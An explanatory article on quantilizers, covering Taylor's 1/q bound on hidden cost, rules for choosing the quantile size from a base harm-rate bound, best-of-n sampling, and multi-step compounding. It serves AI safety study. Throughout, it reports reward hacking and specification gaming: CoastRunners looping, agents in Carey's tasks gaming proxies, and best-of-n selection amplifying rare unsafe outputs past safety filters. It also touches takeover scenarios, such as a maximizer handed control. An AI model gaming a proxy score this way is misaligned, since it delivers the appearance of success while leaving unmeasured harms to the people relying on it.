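# Bounding the Base Distribution's Harm Rate to Choose a Quantilizer's Quantile Size

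## What is a quantilizer, and what does its guarantee say?

A quantilizer is a decision-making system that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a set of trusted actions, instead of picking the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Her paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", appeared in the proceedings of AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. The design is attractive because of a theorem that, under fairly weak assumptions, limits a quantilizer's unnoticed harm to a fixed multiple of the harm done by the trusted behaviour it starts from.

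Taylor was worried about systems that maximize a utility function, meaning a numerical score for actions or their outcomes. If the score leaves out something that people care about, a maximizer has no reason to protect it. The paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that ignores whether it crashes the market in the process. Milder versions have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several, including an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race, and simulated walkers, evolved for speed, that grew large legs and fell over. In both cases the score was a decent guide to ordinary behaviour but became unreliable for the behaviour that scored best.

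### The definition

A quantilizer's *base distribution* gives each available action *a* a probability p(a). It represents behaviour that the designers already trust, such as what a person in the same position would probably do. The *proxy utility* U(a) is the action's explicit score. The *hidden cost* c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm the action does that U leaves out, and nobody has to be able to write it down. The designers want a high U(a) − c(a), but the system can score actions only by U.

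The *quantile size* q is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. A q-quantilizer sorts the actions from highest to lowest proxy utility, with ties in any order. It keeps the top part of the list, where the base probabilities add up to q, and samples from that part in proportion to p. Dividing the base probabilities in that part by q makes them sum to 1. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*, then Q(a) = p(a)/q for every action wholly inside the top part and Q(a) = 0 for every action wholly below it. If an action straddles the cut, it gets the remaining probability.

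At q = 1 the quantilizer keeps every action and imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it settles on the highest-scoring action in the base distribution's *support*, the set of actions to which that distribution gives some probability. Even a very small q therefore differs from unrestricted maximization, because at any q the quantilizer cannot choose an action that the base distribution never produces.

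MIRI describes a quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Suppose the goal is to cure cancer, and one high-scoring plan lowers the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. People almost never do this, so the plan has a tiny base probability, and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it however well it scores. The same reasoning helps with an old objection to "satisficing", the policy of accepting any action that clears some threshold. The objection is that building a maximizer and letting it take over is an excellent way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer could also hand over to a maximizer, but if that action has a small base probability, the quantilizer's probability of taking it is limited too.

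### Why the expected cost rises at most 1/q-fold

Let the *base cost* be the expected hidden cost of one draw from the base distribution, which is the sum of p(a)c(a) over all actions a. Taylor's guarantee is that, for any function c, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base cost. The bound is ten times the base cost for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01.

1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Inside the top fraction the two sides are equal, and below it Q(a) is zero. That leaves the straddling action, *b*. Let T be the total base probability of the actions ranked above it. They take up T/q of the quantilizer's probability, so Q(b) = 1 − T/q. The cut falls within *b*, which means T + p(b) ≥ q, and dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − T/q ≤ p(b)/q.
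2. Since c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality: Q(a)c(a) ≤ p(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all actions gives the quantilizer's expected cost on the left and the base cost divided by q on the right.

We call 1/q the *amplification factor*. The *density ratio*, Q(a)/p(a), is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. Step 1 gives an upper bound on this ratio, and the rest of the argument follows from that bound.

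The bound holds even if the proxy utility U is badly wrong or ranks the most harmful actions first. But it only limits expected harm to a multiple of the base cost, so a limit in actual units of harm requires a defensible upper limit on the base cost, a *base-cost bound*. Carey includes this in the problem definition by calling human demonstrations "k-adequate" if the expected hidden loss under them is at most k. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is then at most k/q. The rationale is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should show it in the demonstrations. The guarantee covers only a single decision, and a long run of decisions needs separate treatment.

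Step 2 fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose one action does 100 units of unseen harm and another does 100 units of unseen good, each with base probability 0.01. The average hidden cost under the base distribution is zero, so the bound of ten times that average is also zero. But if the harmful action ranks in the top tenth and the beneficial one does not, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful action with probability 0.1 and never takes the beneficial one, so its expected hidden cost is 10. Taylor was aware of the problem, and MIRI lists the case where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility among the design's known weaknesses.

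How much of the guarantee still holds depends on whether the hidden effects are limited. Carey shows that if the hidden benefit of any action has an upper limit, a weaker guarantee holds. If only the harm has a limit, either plain imitation or plain optimization gives the better guarantee, and quantilization has no advantage. If neither has a limit, only imitation keeps any guarantee. The theorem applies again if we count only harms and don't let unseen benefits cancel them, but the base cost is then larger.

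### A worked example

If a base distribution has exactly one harmful action, with probability 0.01 and hidden cost 100, then the *harm rate*, the probability that one draw causes this harm, is 0.01, and the base cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. For q = 0.1, the guarantee is that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10.

The quantilizer's actual expected cost depends on where the harmful action ranks. If the action lies in the top tenth, its probability rises to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and the expected cost is 10, exactly the bound. If it lies below the cut, the quantilizer never takes it and the expected cost is zero, which makes the quantilizer safer than the people it imitates. If it straddles the cut, the expected cost falls between these values. For example, if the actions ranked above it have a total base probability of 0.095, the quantilizer takes the harmful action with the remaining probability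 of 0.05, and the expected cost is 5.

The same arithmetic works for any number of harmful actions. If a share s of the base cost comes from actions in the top q fraction, the quantilizer's expected cost is s/q times the base cost. When harm and score are unrelated, s should be near q, and the quantilizer's expected cost is about the same as the base distribution's. When the harmful act itself earns the high score, as in accounting fraud where the proxy utility is reported profit, s is close to 1 and the 1/q bound is tight. An operator who could measure s could use s/q instead of 1/q, which can be much smaller. But measuring s requires recognising the costs that the proxy utility leaves out, and designers who could do that reliably would include those costs in the score.

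The bound can also be loose when q is very small. At q = 0.001 in this example, the bound on expected cost is 1,000, although no action costs more than 100. Once q falls below the base probability of the top-ranked action, the quantilizer always chooses that action, so lowering q further raises the bound without changing the quantilizer's behavior.

### The optimality theorem

Suppose we know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that the base cost is at most some number B. Taylor proved that the quantilizer then has the highest expected proxy utility of all selection rules with the same worst-case expected cost.

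To see why, let *x* be the action at which a rule S has its largest density ratio, t = S(x)/p(x). For all we know, the hidden cost falls entirely on *x*, with c(x) = B/p(x). The base cost is then B, as allowed, and the rule's expected cost is S(x) × B/p(x) = tB. By the same three steps as before, no other allowed cost function can make the rule's expected cost higher. So a rule's worst-case expected cost is its largest density ratio times B, and if *x* has no base probability, the worst case has no limit.

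To keep the worst case to B/q, S(a) must therefore be at most p(a)/q for every action a. The q-quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility within these limits. It gives the action with the highest proxy utility as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

Some schemes that look cautious can still have a very large density ratio. Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the example of an agent that maximizes proxy utility plus a bonus for actions that are probable under the base distribution. Such an agent tends to choose one fixed action. If that action has base probability 0.001, its density ratio is 1,000. In a continuous action space, where every single action has probability zero, the ratio has no limit.

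The theorem assumes a good deal of ignorance, but designers often know more than B. If they can recognise a harmful action, they can delete it. If they can justify a *severity cap*, an upper limit on the cost of any single action, a very rare action can no longer carry unlimited hidden cost, and some other rule may outperform the quantilizer. The theorem gives the best rule for each level of worst-case cost, but operators still have to choose q by deciding how much expected cost they will accept.

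### Best-of-n as a practical approximation

Real systems rarely have the ranked list of actions and probabilities that the definition requires. A language model has too many possible answers to list, and data on human behaviour is a record of what people happened to do. The LessWrong forum entry *Quantilization* therefore treats the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-n sampling, a close relative in everyday use, draws n independent samples from the base distribution, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score.

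Best-of-n obeys the same kind of bound. It can return an action only if that action turns up at least once in n draws, which has probability at most n × p(a). The density ratio is therefore at most n, and steps 2 and 3 of the proof go through with n in place of 1/q. The bound also follows from an exact formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, if no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns *a* with probability F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ. Here F(a) is the probability that one base draw scores no higher than *a*, and F⁻(a) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. These two probabilities differ by p(a), and for numbers between 0 and 1 the difference of two nth powers is at most n times the difference of the numbers, so best-of-n returns *a* with probability at most n × p(a).

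So best-of-10 has the same tenfold guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer. But the quantilizer stays in the top tenth (apart from any action that straddles the cutoff), while best-of-10 returns an action from outside it whenever all ten draws miss, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. By the optimality theorem, best-of-10 cannot get more proxy utility than the quantilizer under the same tenfold bound, and it usually gets less. Its advantage is that it requires only the ability to sample actions and score them.

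In the worked example, if the harmful action ranks first, best-of-10 returns it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, so the expected cost is 9.6, just under the bound of 10. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse the same effect in a pipeline that filters samples with a learned safety model and then returns the highest-scoring sample that passes. If unsafe outputs that pass the filter and outscore every safe one have a base probability of 1%, the pipeline returns an unsafe output with probability of at least about 0.63 at 100 samples and 0.99 at 500. This can happen even when the average errors of the filter and the scorer are very small, because rare mistakes add little to an average over the base distribution but selecting by score can make them much more likely to be returned.

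An experiment found the same general pattern, though for answer quality rather than safety. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with an imperfect reward model as the scorer. Raising n corresponds to shrinking q. As n grew, accuracy improved at first and later declined, while the reward model's scores remained high.

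People who tune language models often measure distance from the base distribution by an average, but the quantilizer's guarantee needs a maximum. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.40 for n = 10. A limit of 1.40 on the KL divergence alone would protect much less than best-of-10 does. A policy within that limit could raise the probability of the harmful action in the worked example from 1% to about 45%, while best-of-10 can raise it to at most 10%. Wachi and colleagues derive a bound from the average of the density ratio itself. By their formula, a policy with an average ratio of 10 can still raise the probability from 1% to about 31%.

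The bound of n on the density ratio also requires every draw to come from the base distribution. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search build candidates step by step, discarding some and extending others, so the number of finished candidates no longer limits the ratio. Wachi and colleagues exclude both methods from their results.

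## How does a bound on the base distribution's cost fix the quantile size?

A base-cost bound turns the quantilizer's guarantee into a rule for choosing q. Write B for the bound and C for the *cost budget*, the largest expected hidden cost that the operators will accept from the quantilizer. The guarantee then limits the quantilizer's expected hidden cost to B/q. To keep B/q within C, the operators need

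q ≥ B/C.

A smaller q brings more proxy utility, so operators who want as much of it as the budget allows will set q to B/C. They choose C by deciding how much risk is acceptable, but B is a factual claim about the base distribution and may be false.

Suppose the hidden harm is a catastrophe that can happen at most once per task. If we measure cost in catastrophes, the base cost is the harm rate. If the operators can justify a bound of one catastrophe per million tasks for the base distribution and will accept one per ten thousand from the quantilizer, the smallest q they can use is 0.000001/0.0001 = 0.01. They can sample from the top 1% of the base distribution or run best-of-100, since best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. Both rates must use the same unit of work, here one task.

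### When the bound is wrong

If the true rate is 50 catastrophes per million tasks, the theorem guarantees only that the quantilizer with q = 0.01 will cause at most one catastrophe per 200 tasks on average, which is 50 times over budget. In general, if the operators set q = B/C and the true base cost is m times B, the guaranteed upper bound on cost is m times C. To stay within budget at the true rate, they would have needed q = 0.5, which does little more than discard the worse-scoring half of what the base distribution produces.

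If harm is unrelated to the score, the actual rate stays near the base distribution's 50 per million, which is half the budget. But the quantilizer exceeds its budget if the top 1% of actions account for more than 2% of the base distribution's catastrophes. If a bound of one per million were correct, the quantilizer would stay within budget even if every catastrophe came from the top 1%.

If the true rate were 200 per million, no value of q would qualify, because the rule would require q ≥ 2 and q can't exceed 1. Even with imitation, at q = 1, the cost would be twice the budget. A smaller q might be safer if the harmful actions score badly, but the operators would have no guarantee of that. They would have to find a better base distribution, accept a larger budget or leave the task alone. If instead B exceeds C but the true base cost doesn't, imitation would be acceptable, and better evidence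 might lower B enough to show it.

### Choosing q without a fixed budget

Designers may prefer not to fix a budget in advance, because they would accept more hidden cost in return for enough extra proxy utility. Carey's formalization covers this case. He writes an action's true performance as U(a) + I(a), where U is the explicit reward (the proxy utility) and I is an "implicit reward" that the designers have not written down. A hidden cost is a negative implicit reward, and the k of his "k-adequate" demonstrations is the base-cost bound under another name. If no implicit reward is positive, a q-quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

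E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is the quantilizer's own average proxy utility. Shrinking q raises the first term and enlarges the second. The best q, on this approach, is the one with the highest guaranteed performance. The comparison makes sense only if proxy utility and hidden cost are in the same units, so the designers must be able to say how much proxy utility a unit of harm is worth.

Carey takes k as known. The earlier *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also treats its quantilising agent's threshold as given. It lists as an open question when an agent could adapt the threshold by itself as it interacts with its environment.

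An example shows how much depends on k. Suppose that proxy utility under the base distribution is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that a draw scores above u with probability e⁻ᵘ. Then:

1. The top q fraction begins at the score ln(1/q), because that is where e⁻ᵘ equals q.
2. In an exponential distribution, scores above any cut exceed it by 1 on average. The quantilizer's average proxy utility is therefore 1 + ln(1/q).
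3. The guarantee is 1 + ln(1/q) − k/q. Its derivative with respect to q is −1/q + k/q², which is zero at q = k.
4. At that point the penalty k/q equals 1 and the guarantee is ln(1/k).

If k = 0.01, the best choice is q = 0.01, which guarantees about 4.6, while imitation guarantees 0.99. The last column of the table shows the guarantees for the same choices if k is really 0.1.

| q | Average proxy utility | Guarantee if k = 0.01 | Guarantee if k = 0.1 |
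|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 3.20 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 4.61 | −4.39 |
| 0.001 | 7.91 | −2.09 | −92.09 |

If a designer believes that k is 0.01 and picks q = 0.01, but k is really 0.1, the guarantee is about −4.4. The right choice would have been q = 0.1, with a guarantee of 2.3, and even plain imitation would have guaranteed 0.9. Imitation has a better guarantee than q = 0.01 whenever the true k is above roughly 0.047, which is less than five times the assumed value.

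The opposite mistake, overstating k, lowers the guarantee much less. A designer who believes that k is 0.1 when it is really 0.01 picks q = 0.1 and gets a guarantee of 3.2 instead of 4.6. In general, if the true k is m times the assumed one, the guarantee falls short of the best available by m − 1 − ln m. Understating k tenfold lowers the guarantee by 6.7 units, while overstating it tenfold lowers it by 1.4. For a fiftyfold error, the losses are about 45 and 2.9. So designers who are unsure of k should err towards a larger value, and therefore a larger q.

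The answer q = k is specific to the exponential distribution. For any distribution, the guarantee is the sum of proxy utility over the top fraction q of the ranking, weighted by base probability, minus k, all divided by q. Lowering the cut to admit more actions raises the guarantee as long as their scores are above it, so the best cut is where the score of the last action admitted equals the guarantee. If proxy utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best quantile size is q = √(2k), which for k = 0.01 is about 0.14, fourteen times the exponential answer. An even spread has no long tail of very high scores, so selecting a smaller top fraction gains less. If every action has the same score, selection gains nothing and imitating the base distribution is best.

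With a fixed budget, B and C determine q. Without one, q also depends on the shape of the proxy distribution. The designers can study that shape by drawing actions from the base distribution and scoring them, but they can't study the hidden cost this way.

### Hidden benefits and limited losses

The formula E[U] − k/q assumes that unseen effects are never good. Carey extends it to the case where they can be good up to some limit, which we can call b. The argument measures how far each action's hidden effect falls short of the best possible one, b − I(a). This shortfall is never negative, and its average under the base distribution is at most k + b. The 1/q bound therefore applies to it, and the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b again gives the limit on the quantilizer's expected net hidden loss:

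(k + b)/q − b.

With a budget C for the net loss, the rule becomes q ≥ (k + b)/(C + b). Even small hidden benefits greatly increase the smallest permissible q. In the catastrophe example, k was one per million and C was one per ten thousand, which allowed q = 0.01. If ordinary actions can have an unseen benefit worth one ten-thousandth of a catastrophe, the smallest permissible q rises to about 0.5. If the benefit can be worth a thousandth of a catastrophe, it rises to 0.91, which is close to imitating the base distribution.

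Carey's proof constructs the worst case responsible for this. Every action but one has the full hidden benefit b, and the other is harmful enough to pull the average down to −k. The base distribution then looks almost harmless on balance because many small benefits offset a serious harm. A quantilizer can make the harmful action 1/q times as likely, but it can't increase the benefits in the same way because nearly every action already has them.

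The position changes if hidden losses have a limit L but hidden benefits do not. Now the optimizer, which simply takes the highest-scoring action, has a guarantee too: it gets the maximum of U and loses at most L. Imitation guarantees the base distribution's average U, minus k. Carey shows that no mixture of the two strategies, and no quantilizer, can guarantee more than the better of these figures. (The theorem as printed puts every strategy below both figures. That is too strong, since each of the two strategies attains its own figure, but the proof does support the weaker claim.)

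A quantilizer does badly here because it drops the low-scoring actions. For all the designers know, one of the dropped actions has an enormous hidden benefit and every other action has the full hidden loss L. The benefit keeps the demonstrations k-adequate, but the quantilizer never takes that action. It therefore guarantees only its average proxy utility minus L, while the optimizer has the same loss and a higher proxy utility. Suppose again that U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with k = 0.01. Imitation guarantees 0.49 and optimization guarantees 1 − L, so optimization is better if L is below 0.51. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.95 − L, which is worse than optimization for every L.

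This result depends on the possibility of unlimited hidden benefits. If there are none, the quantilizer's worst-case loss is the smaller of k/q and L, and the quantilizer can beat both imitation and optimization. In the same example with L = 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.14 guarantees about 0.86, compared with 0.49 for imitation and zero for optimization.

### Bounding the squared error instead

People who train reward models (learned scorers that rate a language model's answers) usually measure the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward on answers drawn from the base distribution, rather than k. If ε is the square root of that average, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expected error under a new policy is at most ε times the square root of that policy's average density ratio. For a quantilizer, the average density ratio is at most 1/q, so the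 expected hidden loss is at most ε/√q. Keeping this bound within C requires q ≥ (ε/C)².

This version grows more slowly as q shrinks, and it needs no assumption about whether the hidden effects are good or bad, because squaring removes the sign. If the score is off by about 0.01 on every answer, a 0.01-quantilizer loses at most 0.1 by this formula, while the k/q bound is 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that the square-root growth is unavoidable when the designers know only the squared error. For any selection method and any average density ratio A from 16 up to the largest possible, there are cases in which the method's true reward is at least ¼√(Aε²) below that of some policy whose average ratio is at most A.

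The squared-error version is far weaker for rare catastrophes, however. If the only error is a catastrophe of cost 1 with probability one in a million, ε is 0.001. At q = 0.01, the formula limits the expected loss to 0.01, while k/q limits it to 0.0001. A reward model's small average squared error is therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes but poor evidence about the harms that a cost budget is usually meant to limit.

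### Experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each one, he ranked recorded human games by their proxy score, kept the top q fraction, and trained a neural network to copy their moves. He compared this network with an imitator trained on all the games and with a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

| Task | Human games | Proxy reward | True performance |
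|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | The in-game score | The score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The paper is inconsistent about which quantile sizes it tested. Its description of the methods gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

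The reinforcement-learning agent gamed the proxy on all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had better true performance on every task.

The quantilizers had mixed results against imitation. In Hopper-RR, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. So the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is true only of the comparison with reinforcement learning.

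The results also don't match the theory. The guarantee applies to only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball-RR, because its hidden reward is never positive. The quantilizers didn't beat imitation on that task, and their proxy scores didn't even rise reliably as q shrank. Quantilization did best on Hopper-RR, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

Carey points to two sources of error that the theorem doesn't cover. The quantilizer has only samples from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the behaviour it copies. A shortage of data may have made both worse. The top 1% of the games comes to about 38 in Hopper-RR, nine in Mountain Car-RR and four in Video Pinball-RR, and four games is very little data for training a deep network. The experiments also don't test the rule for choosing q, because Carey set q by hand and reports no value of k for any task.

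Later experiments with language models examine a closely related choice, the number of samples in best-of-n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) first built a case where they knew exactly how the proxy failed. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, true reward rose to a peak and then fell. When the disagreement was confined to the top 5%, a better-tuned, softer form of selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. A quantilizer with q of 0.05 or less would have drawn all its answers from that top 5%, where the proxy was misleading.

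They then tested small reward models trained on preference data as proxies, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward, on 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some of these proxies produced the same rise and fall. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best policy was the base distribution, which is equivalent to q = 1.

Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the "hacking threshold" and give an algorithm for finding it. True reward has at most one turning point as n increases if it changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. They state this as a theorem for any true reward, which is too general. If true reward changes direction twice along the ranking, best-of-n can improve, get worse and improve again, so a search might settle on the wrong peak.

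Their algorithm requires a sample of answers with true reward scores, perhaps from a stronger reward model that takes more compute to run. With these scores, the designers can measure how much selection helps instead of relying on a worst-case bound. But this measures average reward, and a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million would barely affect the average near the peak unless the scorer detected it and penalised it enormously.

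Another approach leaves the strength of selection alone and lowers the scores of unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that best-of-n is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers from the base distribution, and it subtracts a penalty that is larger for less typical answers. If the penalised score never exceeds the true reward, selection has no hidden cost to amplify, and B is zero. The designers then have to justify the claim that the penalty is large enough for every answer the system might select.

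## Should the harm rate be counted per action, per task or per deployment?

The calculations so far have treated the quantilizer's work as a single draw, which can be a keystroke, a complete answer or a year's plan. The theorem holds for any of these, provided that the base harm rate and q refer to the same kind of draw. If the operators measure harm per task, the quantilizer has to rank and sample complete ways of doing the task. If it ranks and samples each step separately, it can multiply the per-task harm rate by far more than 1/q.

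### Compounding over steps

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Quantilizing every step can multiply each of these by up to 1/q, so a sequence of T steps can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, that factor is 2²⁰, or about a million. If the base distribution causes one catastrophe per million tasks, the upper bound on the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe per task is about 1, which is too high to guarantee anything.

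The worst case requires a harmful sequence in which every step scores well. This can happen when the score reflects expected future outcomes, because a step-by-step quantilizer can then pursue a long-term goal through a series of actions, each of which a person might easily take on its own.

To limit the increase in expected harm over a sequence of T steps to a factor of F, the operators need q = F^(−1/T) at each step. For a factor of 100 over 20 steps, q is about 0.79, so the quantilizer can discard only about the worst fifth of the options at each step.

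| Steps | Largest factor at q = 0.5 | Largest factor at q = 0.9 | q per step for a total factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1 million | 8.2 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 38,000 | 0.955 |
| 500 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 8 × 10²² | 0.991 |

Taylor gives an example of the difference. An agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Such pairs have 1/64 of the base probability, so a harm that occurs only in those pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent quantilizes the two games together with the same q, it samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely.

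The separate quantilizers earn more on average, 1.875 against 1.667, because they optimize harder. Under the same eightfold limit on pairs, they would need q ≈ 0.35 in each game and would earn 1.646.

### Whole answers and single tokens

A language model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so operators can select among whole answers or among individual tokens. Best-of-100 on whole answers multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 100, however long the answer is. Keeping the top-scoring 90% at each token multiplies the probability by at most about 1.11 per token, but over 500 tokens this can compound to a factor of about 8 × 10²².

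Selection by paragraph falls in between. Suppose a system writes a ten-paragraph answer and keeps the best of four drafts of each paragraph before going on to the next. The probability of a complete answer can rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, again about a million. Best-of-4 on complete answers also generates forty paragraphs, but it can raise that probability by a factor of only four. Similarly, best-of-10 on each of ten replies in a conversation can raise the probability of any one reply by a factor of ten, and that of the whole conversation by a factor of ten billion. A harm rate per reply is therefore the wrong starting point if the harm comes from the replies combined.

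An agent that acts in the world must predict or simulate complete runs before choosing among them. If the operators instead carry out 100 runs and keep the best result, the side effects of the other 99 also occur. The expected total harm is then 100 times that of a single run from the base distribution, even if the harmful runs all score badly.

### Dividing a deployment's budget among its tasks

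Compounding is not a problem if the hidden costs of separate tasks simply add up. Suppose a deployment consists of N tasks, each with a base cost of at most b. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most b/q on each task, and so at most

N × b/q

over the deployment. To stay within a deployment budget D, the operators need q ≥ Nb/D.

In the earlier example, a base bound of one catastrophe per million tasks and a budget of one per ten thousand allowed q = 0.01. Over 10,000 tasks, that budget allows one expected catastrophe. If the operators accept only 0.01 expected catastrophes over the whole deployment, they need q ≥ 0.1 for 1,000 tasks. For 10,000 tasks they need q = 1, which means imitating the base distribution, and for a longer deployment even imitation is over budget.

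The value of q can differ between tasks. Suppose that half of 1,000 tasks have a base cost of one per million, the other half have one per hundred thousand, and the budget is again 0.01. A single q would have to be 0.55. If proxy utility is exponentially distributed, as in the earlier example, the best division gives every task an equal share of the budget, so the safer tasks get q = 0.1 and the riskier ones get q = 1, which is imitation. Selection then raises proxy utility by an average of 1.15 per task, compared with 0.60 for the single q.

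This arithmetic requires b to hold in the situations that the quantilizer's own earlier choices create. Suppose a person's first choice leads to a risky situation with probability 0.001, and the second choice then does harm with probability 0.1. Over many people, the second choice does harm at a rate of 0.0001. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes both choices, it can raise the first probability to 0.01 and the second to 1. The harm rate is then 0.01, a hundred times the human rate, although a single action causes the harm. Multiplying the human rate by 1/q only once would give a bound of 0.001, which is too low.

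### Why quantilizers do badly in repeated games

The harm from a series of actions is not always the sum of the harms from each action. Taylor imagines a trading system that buys or sells one Google share every minute, with a base distribution that gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the file as a program. If the choices encode a hostile AI, the result is a catastrophe. No single choice is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so if harms were additive, the system's expected harm would be at most twice that of the base distribution. Yet the system is certain to produce a sequence that random trading would almost never produce.

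The example is contrived, and Taylor doesn't expect independent quantilization to produce this outcome, but it shows that a limit on each choice does not limit the sequence. The same is true of more ordinary harms that occur only after enough small lapses. Suppose a person skips a safety check with probability 0.01 at each of ten steps, and an accident follows if at least five checks are missed. The human accident rate is about 2.4 in 100 million. If skipping checks saves time and so scores well, quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 raises the chance of a skip to 0.1 and the accident rate to about 1.6 in a thousand, nearly 70,000 times the human rate, without any planning or coordination across steps.

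The operators could avoid the additive assumption by quantilizing the whole deployment as one choice. The 1/q guarantee then holds however harms combine across tasks, but the average task improves very little. Suppose the scores on N tasks are independent and normally distributed. The total score's standard deviation grows only as √N, so choosing from the top 1% of deployments improves the average task by 2.67/√N standard deviations. For 10,000 tasks that is 0.027, while quantilizing each task with q = 0.01 gains 2.67. Quantilizing the tasks separately under the same overall factor of 100 would gain even less, under 0.002, because q would have to be about 0.9995 for each task.

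A quantilizer that makes many choices can keep either the general guarantee or a useful amount of optimization, but it needs some assumption about the structure of the harm to keep both. This dilemma is a large part of the reason for Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

### Kosoy's quantilization for Markov decision processes

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, works out such an assumption for a finite Markov decision process (MDP). This model has a finite number of states and actions, and the current state and chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a known reward. A *reference policy*, such as a person's way of acting, replaces the base distribution.

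Kosoy models the hidden cost as an unknown, non-negative penalty on each state, which accumulates over time with the same discounting as the reward. The designers know only that the penalty's expected discounted total under the reference policy is at most η (eta), the base-cost bound for the whole run. The *quantilal* policy maximizes the worst-case value of reward minus penalty.

Let Z(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the reference policy's share. Kosoy proves that a policy's worst-case value is

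E[R] − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)),

where E[R] is its expected discounted reward. This has the same form as Carey's guarantee E[U] − k/q, with η in place of k and the largest ratio of time shares in place of 1/q. The proof is similar too, since the worst penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has grown the most. A policy that visits a state the reference policy never reaches has no guarantee.

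The ratio compares time spent in states rather than probabilities of whole sequences, so it need not grow exponentially with the number of steps. It also accounts for how earlier choices lead to later risks. In the two-choice example, a policy that makes the harmful state 100 times as likely has a penalty term of 100η, even though neither choice looks extreme by itself.

The rules of the environment limit how a policy can distribute its time, so a quantilal policy does not simply sample from a top fraction of actions. Kosoy proves that such a policy always exists and can choose its actions from the current state and the time alone. With geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it needs only the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to randomize, and it depends on where the process starts.

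Linear programming finds the guaranteed value in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in the same MDP. Finding a policy within any chosen error of the best also takes polynomial time, and Kosoy later noted that finding the best policy does too. However, the time is polynomial in the size of a full description of the MDP, and a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities and the reference policy's share of time in each state. Kosoy left for later work the case where the agent must learn its environment.

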